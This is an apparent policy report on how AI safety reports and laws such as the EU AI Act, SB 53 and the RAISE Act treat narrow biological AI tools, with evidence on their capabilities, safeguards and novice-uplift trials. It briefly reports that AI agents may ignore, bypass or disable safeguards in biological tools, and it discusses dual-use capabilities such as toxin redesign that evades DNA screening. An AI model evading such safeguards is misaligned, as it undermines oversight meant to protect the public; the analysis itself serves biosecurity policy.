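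The 2026 edition gives biological and chemical tools their own heading. Bengio and colleagues include them for two reasons. Some are adaptable enough to count as general-purpose AI. Others are more specialised, but general-purpose agents can now operate them, so people with less skill can use them through ordinary language.

Neither ground covers a trained scientist who uses a specialised tool directly. The International AI Safety Report discusses such tools anyway, because experiments had shown "the potential for similar risks". Its examples are tools made specifically to create toxins, tools that can produce modified versions of known toxins such as ricin, and the drug-design software that researchers redirected in 2022. In practice, the report included these tools because of the harm they could do, which was also the British government's reason for including narrow AI in 2023.

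This edition gives figures for the field as a whole. One study it cites found high potential for misuse in 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools had high potential for misuse and was fully open. The 61.5 per cent figure is partly a result of the method, because accessibility was a factor in the study's ratings of potential for misuse. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 tools.

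| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological models named as general-purpose | None in the definition | AlphaFold 2 and 3 | AlphaFold 3, Amplify, CellFM, Evo 2 |
| Narrow AI | Excluded, partly for lack of time | Excluded, with no mention of time | Contrasted with general-purpose AI in the glossary |
| Section on biological and chemical risk | About 2 pages | 9 pages | 7 pages |
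| Figures on biological tools | None | Performance of individual models | Shares of tools that are hazardous, open or safeguarded |

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covered biological tools at much greater length than the first. That coverage did not clearly grow again in the 2026 edition, where the whole section was shorter, but the report was also about a third shorter overall and the tools were easier to find in it.

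More evidence was available by then, and the writing group had changed. Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 report on AI and the life sciences, joined for the January 2025 edition. Richard Moulange, first author on the 2023 paper about governing biological design tools, joined for the 2026 edition.

### Gains and losses

The focus on general-purpose AI let the experts follow a fast-changing subject closely. In May 2024 they found no clear evidence that language models helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. In January 2025 they reported that evaluators had preferred a new model's plans for producing biological threats over plans by experts with doctorates 72 per cent of the time. By 2026 several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. A group that tried to cover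 all AI would probably have had less to tell governments about these risks.

The broad definition also let the report cover large protein and DNA models without a new remit from governments. A model like xTrimoPGLM, which researchers can adapt to many biological tasks, would probably count as general-purpose in every edition. The small chemistry model would not, but the 2025 and 2026 editions still use the experiment as evidence.

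The executive summary of the 2026 edition describes biological and chemical risk entirely in terms of general-purpose systems that provide information and might assist novices. It does not mention biological tools or the figures on their safeguards, which the section on biology covers. A minister who read only the summary would not learn that specialised tools might help experts do something new.

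The 2026 edition also gives less information about how capable biological tools have become. The 2025 chart of progress measured biological models alongside language models. The 2026 chart compares only general-purpose systems with human experts, and a separate chart counts biological tools. The number of tools is a poor measure of hazard, because one improved tool could be dangerous even if hundreds of new ones are harmless.

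Other documents have borrowed the report's definition without its explanation about biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 people, adopts the term "general-purpose AI" from the report and puts narrow systems out of scope, giving a self-driving car as an example. It lists text, images, video, audio and robotic actions as types of data that general-purpose models often handle, but does not list DNA or proteins. A researcher could reasonably conclude that a large protein model falls outside the document's priorities, although the report it follows would include one.

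### The UN's scientific panel

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues justified their narrower focus partly by pointing to the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider focus. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. The resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks for an annual summary of research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence". The panel may add thematic briefs but may not prescribe policy. It has 40 members (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*), whose three-year term began in February 2026, according to Minkara. Bengio is one of its two chairs.

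This remit is wider in most respects. It covers benefits as well as risks and is not limited to general-purpose AI, so the panel can examine a hiring tool, a self-driving car or a protein model. It is narrower in one respect, because a July 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) limited the panel to the non-military domain. Under that limit, the panel could study whether a terrorist might misuse a design tool, but it would be harder to include a state's biological weapons programme.

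The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which range from AI science and economics to security, human rights and child safety. Neither the domains nor the mandate for the annual report singles out specialised systems, though biological tools could come under science, health or security.

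The division of labour between the safety report and the panel leaves it unclear who should study specialised AI tools that could cause mass casualties. Bengio and colleagues expected other assessments, including the panel's, to cover the broader effects of AI on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but these tools are a different problem. The panel could study them in its thematic briefs without any change to its mandate.

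## The EU AI Act and later laws on frontier models

Binding laws passed after 2023 mostly cover general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require a model to be general-purpose, so none clearly covers a model that works only with proteins or DNA. A US executive order of June 2026 has no such requirement, but it selects models by their cyber capabilities.

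### The December 2023 deal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI. The first draft set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added rules for these models after generative AI arrived, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

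By autumn 2023 the rules for foundation models were among the most disputed parts of the law. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European companies such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. It created some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most advanced, which the Act describes as models "with systemic risk". The public argument was about companies that make language models. Narrow AI did not visibly feature in it, although France, Germany, Italy and the EU had just agreed at Bletchley that some narrow systems belonged to the frontier.

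The Act treats the two kinds of harm that people had called "narrow AI risk" separately. Everyday harm falls mostly under the rules for high-risk systems, which depend on a system's purpose and apply to narrow systems too, while severe harm from misuse falls mostly under the rules for general-purpose models. Protein design for medical research is not a listed high-risk use, so unless a tool built for it counts as general-purpose, neither set of rules requires the developer to consider whether someone could use the tool to design a toxin.

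### What counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a general-purpose AI model:

- displays "significant generality"
- can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks"
- can become part of a variety of other systems or applications

A large protein model such as xTrimoPGLM-100B easily meets the last condition, because other software can use its predictions. The other two conditions are harder to apply, because the Act does not specify whether several tasks within one science are distinct enough to qualify.

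The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, leave it unclear whether xTrimoPGLM counts as a general model. The European Commission quotes two of them in its published questions and answers. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training "should be considered" general. xTrimoPGLM has 100 billion parameters and learned from unlabelled sequences, so it qualifies on a literal reading. But recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, and the outputs it mentions are text, audio, images and video.

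The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is close to the last test in the Bletchley Declaration, but the Act makes clear which models to compare against. It presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

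Lawmakers considered biological risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including ways of lowering the "barriers to entry" for developing weapons. In the text published by Better Regulation, Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for designating a model, gives "biological sequences" as an example of a relevant type of input or output.

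However, both passages apply only to models that already count as general-purpose. They easily cover a language model that can also read DNA, but a model that reads only DNA must first meet the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). The Act also defines systemic risk as "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow model's potential to cause an epidemic is not a systemic risk in the legal sense.

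### The Commission's language test

In July 2025, two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect, the Commission explained how it would apply the definition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets both parts of a test:

1. Its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP.
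2. It can generate language, as text or audio, or it can generate images or video from text.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission wanted a test that developers could easily check. It thought listing every task a general-purpose model should perform was impractical, whereas training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is meant to correspond to the billion parameters in recital 98. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

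The law firm Freshfields noted that the draft guidelines had used a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. The European Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10²³ FLOP came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This reasoning, like the exemption that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed for small developers, suits language models better than biological ones.

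The European Commission justified the second part of the test on the grounds that language gives a model more abilities than any other type of output. A model that generates language can hold a conversation, record facts and work through a problem. Image and video generators also count because they can produce many different things.

The three test systems give different results:

- A GPT-4-class language model used about 200 times the required compute and generates text, so it is general-purpose. It also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.
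- xTrimoPGLM-100B used about six times the required compute. But it generates protein sequences, so it appears to fail the second part.
- The small chemistry model fails both parts.

The 2023 US executive order also used 10²³ operations, as a lower threshold that covered biological models. In the EU, the same figure covers few biological models because of the language requirement.

A model that passes the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and one that fails can "exceptionally" be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks. xTrimoPGLM might qualify this way, though the Commission's examples, none of which is about biology, weigh against it. They exclude models trained specifically to play chess or to simulate weather or "physical systems", even if their training used 10²⁴ FLOP.

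xTrimoPGLM's Chinese origin would not exempt it, as it very probably did under the US order, because the Act applies to foreign developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market. An exemption for research could matter more. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university that publishes a protein model could often rely on this, or argue that it was not acting commercially and so had not put the model on the market at all.

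### ESM3 and the proposed fixes

In November 2025, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that the guidelines left out the models most likely to make biological attacks worse, while covering the chatbots that might make attacks more common. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) wanted the Act to cover ESM3, an American protein model released in 2024, but concluded in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it currently does not.

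Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version of ESM3 because anyone can download it. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost certainly wrong. The usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they cite. The developers would have had to train on the data about 15 times to reach the Commission's threshold. Hopkins attributes the 10²⁴ figure to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own service. The largest version therefore fails only the language requirement, while the smallest, which is the easiest to misuse, probably fails the compute requirement as well.

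Hopkins proposed two ways of bringing large biological models within the existing guidelines. One is to treat proteins or DNA as a language, since the guidelines never specify human language. Developers do talk about biological models this way, but Qureshi and colleagues are probably right that the guidelines mean human language. The Commission chose language because people use it to communicate and reason about almost anything, and protein sequences cannot be used so broadly.

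The exception for unusually general models is more promising. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict a protein's structure and function, and find a sequence that would fold into a given shape. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts it in a general-purpose category along with the DNA model Evo 2 and leading language models. The International AI Safety Report also counts several biological models as general-purpose.

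Qureshi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that because the guidelines exclude a music generator that can sing lyrics, a model with no human language at all plainly cannot qualify. This does not follow, because the Commission excluded the music generator for performing a narrow set of tasks, and a protein model could perform a wider one. Whether a protein model qualifies depends on whether the Commission would accept different kinds of protein work as "distinct tasks", which neither the Act nor the guidelines specify.

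Hopkins also argued that biological models become more general when combined, because one model's output can serve as another's input. The guidelines offer less support for this argument. They count image generators as general because a single model can produce many kinds of image, regardless of what other software people connect to it.

Even if the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, it would have to designate the model before the stricter rules applied, since the largest version was trained with only about a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. To designate it, the Commission would need evidence that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement,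 and ran no experiments. That is enough to justify an investigation but is a weak basis for a legal decision, which the developer could contest.

They proposed several remedies:

- The Commission could use its existing powers to classify ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as posing systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement, making an exception to it, or adding a test for generality within one field.
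- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.

Hopkins preferred general guidance to decisions about individual models because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, might never hear about some models. The Commission could revise its guidelines without new legislation. But if it removed only the language requirement, the compute threshold would still exclude the downloadable version of ESM3 and the small chemistry model. Amending the Act would take much longer, but it is the only one of these remedies that could cover a hazardous model that is truly narrow. Qureshi and colleagues also suggested using other laws, such as export controls.

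The AI Office does not appear to have answered either argument publicly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the test and its exceptions without mentioning biological models. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but the regulation's opening recitals concern other problems, including delayed technical standards, burdens on smaller companies and non-consensual intimate images.

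Pressure to change the scope has instead focused on the threshold for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold itself. A higher threshold would reduce the number of language models under the stricter rules but would not affect biological models, which are already well below the current one.

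### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and then convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The new bill followed the group's recommendations. The committee's analysis described the bill as focusing on transparency from "the largest developers of the most powerful models".

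The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10²⁶ operations.

xTrimoPGLM falls short of that threshold by a factor of more than 160, and the largest ESM3 by a factor of more than 90. Growth alone might not bring their successors into scope either. A protein model trained with 10²⁷ operations would still need a broad data set and general output, and its developer could reply that it had designed the model only for biology. A model trained on DNA from every kind of organism would have a better claim to broad data, but the same difficulty with general output.

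DLA Piper (2025) noted that California's threshold was the same as the general one in the revoked US order. California did not copy the order's lower threshold for biology, 10²³ operations. The legislature gave no specific reason, but it may have wanted to avoid affecting start-ups, which the lower threshold could have done. In its findings, it called for tracking "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

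The law still covers biological weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A language model's developer could therefore have to consider the risk that the model helps someone use a protein-design program to make or release such a weapon, provided that the model contributes materially to the harm. The developer of the design program has no duties under the law.

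The legislature also recognised that foundation models from smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation, but it did not mention specialised models. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. A compute threshold for biological models would meet these criteria better than a test of how dangerous each model is. But the department's task is to keep the definition focused on "foundation models at the frontier", so it has little room to propose either.

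New York has since adopted California's scope. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Lawmakers dropped the cost condition to match California's definition.

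Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the final law covers only foundation models above the compute threshold. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A start-up that connected another company's language model to biological tools would therefore have no duties under the law, even if the combination was more dangerous than either part.

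### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets out a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

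Under the order, a model counts as a covered frontier model if it reaches a certain level of "advanced cyber capabilities" on classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The order does not require a model to be general-purpose or to exceed any amount of training compute, so a small model that can only find and exploit software flaws might qualify. The order's wording is therefore more open to narrow AI than that of the EU and state laws, even though it uses the word "frontier". Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot easily tell where the threshold is.

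A biological model cannot qualify unless it also has strong cyber capabilities, however much it might help someone design a pathogen. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), a biosecurity newsletter, called the omission of biology conspicuous.

| | GPT-4-class language model | xTrimoPGLM-100B | Small chemistry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Yes | Apparently not, unless the Commission makes an exception | No |
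| EU, systemic risk | Presumed | Only if the Commission accepts it as general-purpose and designates it | No |
| California and New York | No, at about a fifth of the threshold | No | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Depends on a classified cyber test | No | No |

The order's purpose explains much of this choice. Most of its provisions are meant to protect government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities from cyberattacks. In biology, the administration has concentrated on DNA screening and laboratory research. Cyber capabilities are also easier to test safely than biological design, since the NSA can run a model against software on isolated computers.

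## Biological AI models since 2023, their capabilities and safeguards

Since the Bletchley summit, biological AI models have become more numerous and more capable, and very few have safeguards. Laws on frontier AI mostly don't cover them. How much this matters depends partly on whether general-purpose models can now operate biological models or replace them. By late 2026 there was good evidence that general-purpose models can operate biological models, but much less evidence that they can replace them.

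### The growth of the field

Epoch AI's first survey covered nearly a hundred biological models. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov announced that the group had expanded its dataset to more than 360 models. Training compute and training dataset size had risen steeply from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly since. Epoch AI's January 2024 estimate of eight- to tenfold annual growth was therefore a poor predictor of later growth.

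A second database, published by Epoch AI in 2026, lists 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch's researchers searched for scientific papers, used language models to sift about 34,000 results, and had a language model extract the details of each system. They checked 72 notable models by hand, along with every entry that reported a safeguard. The database has little information on models that drug companies build for themselves and never describe in public.

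Most of the models are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. The largest biological training runs use around 10²⁴ FLOP, still about a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier language models. Epoch AI thinks that the supply of good data limits biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities someone could misuse. This agrees with the National Academies' view and strengthens the case against relying on compute alone to find hazardous biological models.

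About 23 per cent of the models in the database have openly available weights, and 58 per cent have open code for running them. The share with open weights is lower than in the first survey, in which anyone could download the vast majority of models. But the two surveys are hard to compare, because the first drew partly on popular downloads, while the second includes many obscure papers whose writers may never have released a usable model. Only 3.8 per cent of the models are available solely through an interface that the developer controls.

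One in five biological AI models is an adaptation of an earlier one, and 58 of these adaptations are based on Meta's ESM-2. A safeguard in a popular base model could in principle carry over to many models adapted from it, but nobody can add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers of the newest models differ on whether to release them openly. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs attributes large gains in its latest system to proprietary data and methods, and does not give outsiders access to it. But the team behind ESM3 moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and released its new protein models openly in 2026, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026).

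### How many models have safeguards

Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent of the models in the 2025 dataset, though the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. In the 2026 database the share is 3.2 per cent, but that includes frontier language models, 95 per cent of which have some documented safeguard. Among all the other models the share is 1.4 per cent, or fewer than 20 systems.

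Developers of frontier language models mostly protect them by filtering requests and answers during use, which requires the developers to keep control of the models. Among biological models with safeguards, Epoch AI found that only 6 per cent used such filtering, while about two-thirds used safety training after the main training run and about a third left dangerous sequences out of the training data.

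Testing before release is just as rare. Only 2.5 per cent of the 1,196 models have a documented risk assessment, and 2.3 per cent report a test of a risky capability. Frontier language models account for more than half of each group. Many of the other models may not need an assessment or a test. For example, a model that predicts how well a drug dissolves is unlikely to help anyone cause an epidemic. The low percentages are worrying only to the extent that some of the unprotected models are hazardous, and a separate project tried to determine whether they are.

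### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a risk index of AI-enabled biological tools. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. They sorted these into eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties.

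The team judged that 367 of the tools might have capabilities at the frontier of their field, and picked 57 of those to represent different tasks and designs. They then scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the scores:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
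| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the 13 tools it rated Red can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Eight of the 13 were fully open source. The International AI Safety Report took its figures on high-risk tools from this index.

The team chose the 57 tools deliberately, so 23 per cent is not an estimate for the whole field. The index also does not record what anyone has managed to do with the tools, and its first recommendations include testing the priority tools in depth. Most of the 57 were less than 18 months old at the time of the research, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory that will update the ratings as new tools appear.

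The index helps to tell hazardous narrow systems from harmless ones, a problem the 2023 documents left open. The team found reason for concern in about half of the leading tools it scored and could set the rest aside. A regulator could start from such a list but would have to defend each judgement to the developers concerned.

In 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, looked for demonstrations of worrying AI capabilities and matched them to the categories of laboratory research that already worried biosecurity specialists. Scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of these capabilities, the design of viral variants that can evade immunity. Work on more toxic molecules, including the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, had been done only on computers. Pannu and colleagues, like Halstead, knew of no published outside assessment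 of a biological AI model.

### Evo 2 and the excluded viruses

Evo 2 is the best-known attempt to make an open biological model safer by limiting what it learns. The Arc Institute and its partners trained it on DNA from a wide range of organisms. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to matter, for example by disrupting a gene, and can generate new DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as xTrimoPGLM-100B.

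Evo 2's developers assessed its risks before release and left certain viral sequences out of the training data, chiefly those of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In their own tests, Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses, so the exclusion worked on the model as released.

Data exclusion is much less secure against someone who has the weights, which the developers published. Epoch AI cites it as an example of a safeguard that is easy to remove, since further training on the missing data can restore the capability. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, saying such capabilities may be "partially recoverable", and adds that coding agents may help people rebuild what developers have filtered out. Data exclusion still raises the skill and effort that misuse requires, and it protects against people who use the model without modifying it. It does little to stop a capable laboratory,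 the kind of user of biological design tools that Sandbrink feared most.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In September 2025, researchers in California reported using fine-tuned versions of Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete virus genomes. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The team had the genomes made and tested them on the common gut bacterium *E. coli*.

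Sixteen of roughly 300 tested phage designs produced working viruses. Several were more infectious than their natural templates, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). Scientists may eventually use such phages against antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

Six months earlier, the National Academies had concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. The phage work does not quite contradict this, because the team started from a natural phage with a very small genome and asked for variations on it. But it did bring the field closer to one of the committee's triggers for government action, a model that can reliably generate a new virus able to replicate. The new phages replicate, but 19 designs failed for every one that succeeded, so the process was not reliable.

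The result is also weak evidence about human viruses. A phage only has to infect a bacterium and multiply, and a laboratory can check thousands of attempts cheaply and safely. A virus that causes a pandemic must also evade an immune system and pass from person to person, and good data on those traits are scarce. NTI reported in spring 2026 that large biological models still generalised poorly, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Small tools built for one purpose were often better. In one comparison, specialised models outperformed general DNA models at predicting how active a gene would be, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

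The evidence on toxins is similarly mixed. Microsoft researchers showed that AI could rewrite harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' software failed to recognise them, and suppliers began to update that software. However, the researchers only predicted that the rewritten proteins would keep their harmful structure. Later laboratory work with harmless stand-ins, cited in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI tools still struggle to produce sequences that both escape detection and work.

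### Agents that operate biological tools

The British discussion paper of 2023 forecast that frontier AI could make biological tools easier to use, and that it might one day have similar abilities itself. The first forecast has held up much better than the second.

OpenAI's models did poorly in an early test on a task with AlphaFold, reported in the system card (a developer's public account of a model's abilities and risks) for o1. A specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and the other models tested, including o1, never succeeded.

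Lee and colleagues at RAND ran a fuller test in 2026 with seven leading language models set up as agents that could browse the web and write and run code. Four were closed models and three had open weights. In the first part, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a task. Six of the seven scored above 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions about what tools do. They did worse when the question described a specific biological goal, even not counting the many times a closed model refused to answer.

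In the second part, the agents had to use two tools that the Global Risk Index had rated a high priority. One task was to reproduce published calculations with EVEscape, which predicts how viruses escape immunity. The other was to redesign a protein with ESM3. Most of the agents that attempted the tasks could do them, but not every time. They often failed because of a single data-handling mistake that a patient user might have caught. Giving the agents more biological background did not reliably help.

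The exercises were deliberately simple. Lee and colleagues did not check whether any redesigned protein would work, and they left out the filtering and laboratory testing that a real project needs. The results show that agents can get a novice past the first obstacles, such as finding a tool, installing it and preparing its inputs.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the most capable models in the test, declined most of the tasks involving viral proteins. The open-weight models refused far less often and chose tools about as well. A safeguard in a closed language model therefore prevents misuse of a biological tool only by people who use that model. Safeguards inside the biological tools do not solve this problem either. A RAND experiment from July 2026, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, suggests that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

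### Protein design by a general-purpose model

The strongest evidence that general models can run such tools came in August 2026 from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which two models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein.

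Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, working for 24 to 48 hours without human help on any design decision. They studied each target, installed and ran openly available design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound, without knowing which model had designed each one. Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets.

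Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares this with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent in such projects. Biohub, whose specialists used their own new model on five targets, reported higher rates:

| Designer | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical campaign, according to Anthropic | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 22.6% |
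| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% |
| Biohub's specialists, depending on the target | 36–88% |

The ranking is only approximate because the targets differed, and some are much harder than others. A direct comparison is possible for one target, a protein called RBX1. In an open competition to design binders for it, 9 of 245 entries worked. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 worked, and the best bound about 11 times more tightly than the winning entry when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. On another target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, all 90 of Claude's designs failed.

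Claude had a lot of expert help in advance. Anthropic's staff wrote about 16,000 words of instructions on how to run a design campaign and refined them over test runs. They also provided $10,000 to $50,000 of computing per campaign. Anthropic has published the instructions, which a novice would not have written, and every design program Claude used is free to download. Binding is a much simpler property than toxicity or transmissibility. The experiment shows that an agent can replace weeks of skilled computer work in one well-studied field with plenty of data. Anthropic considered this ability dual-use, and in August it was still withholding protein design from general users of its most capable model.

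Claude succeeded by running the specialised tools rather than by matching them with its own knowledge of biology, and its results depended on how good the tools were. This fits poorly with the second forecast, that general models would develop similar abilities themselves. The nearest thing to support for it is that agents have become good at writing software, though any biological tool they built would still be a narrow one. NTI found that coding agents could now help to build new biological tools as well as run existing ones, and the Frontier Model Forum expects them to use published papers to reproduce some functions of restricted tools.

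### Trials with novices

Someone still has to physically produce what a model designs, and in 2023 many experts expected most novices to lack the laboratory skill to do it. Two studies published in February 2026 reached very different results because one tested people on laboratory work and the other tested them on work at a computer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without their usual biological safety filters.

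Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is well within what chance could produce. The models often gave wrong advice on which genetic material to order, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The trial is not evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it could not have detected a modest benefit. Participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible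 range from a slight handicap (0.74) to a substantial benefit (2.62).

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, though the experts had worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky information from the models despite their safeguards.

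The study had only 57 participants, and everyone knew which group they were in. But an effect of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, and it agrees with the British institute's finding that language models help non-experts write feasible protocols. NTI describes another laboratory trial in which more people reached their goals with language models than without them, but it had too few participants to be conclusive.

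None of these trials tested whether a biological design tool would let a trained scientist do something new, so they can't establish how dangerous narrow tools are. They also used models more than a year old. Later system cards are less reassuring than the laboratory trial, though they rely more on the developers' own judgement. According to NTI's summary of the April 2026 cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models are at about the same level. Each could meaningfully help someone with some technical background, but neither could replace an expert in developing a new catastrophic weapon.

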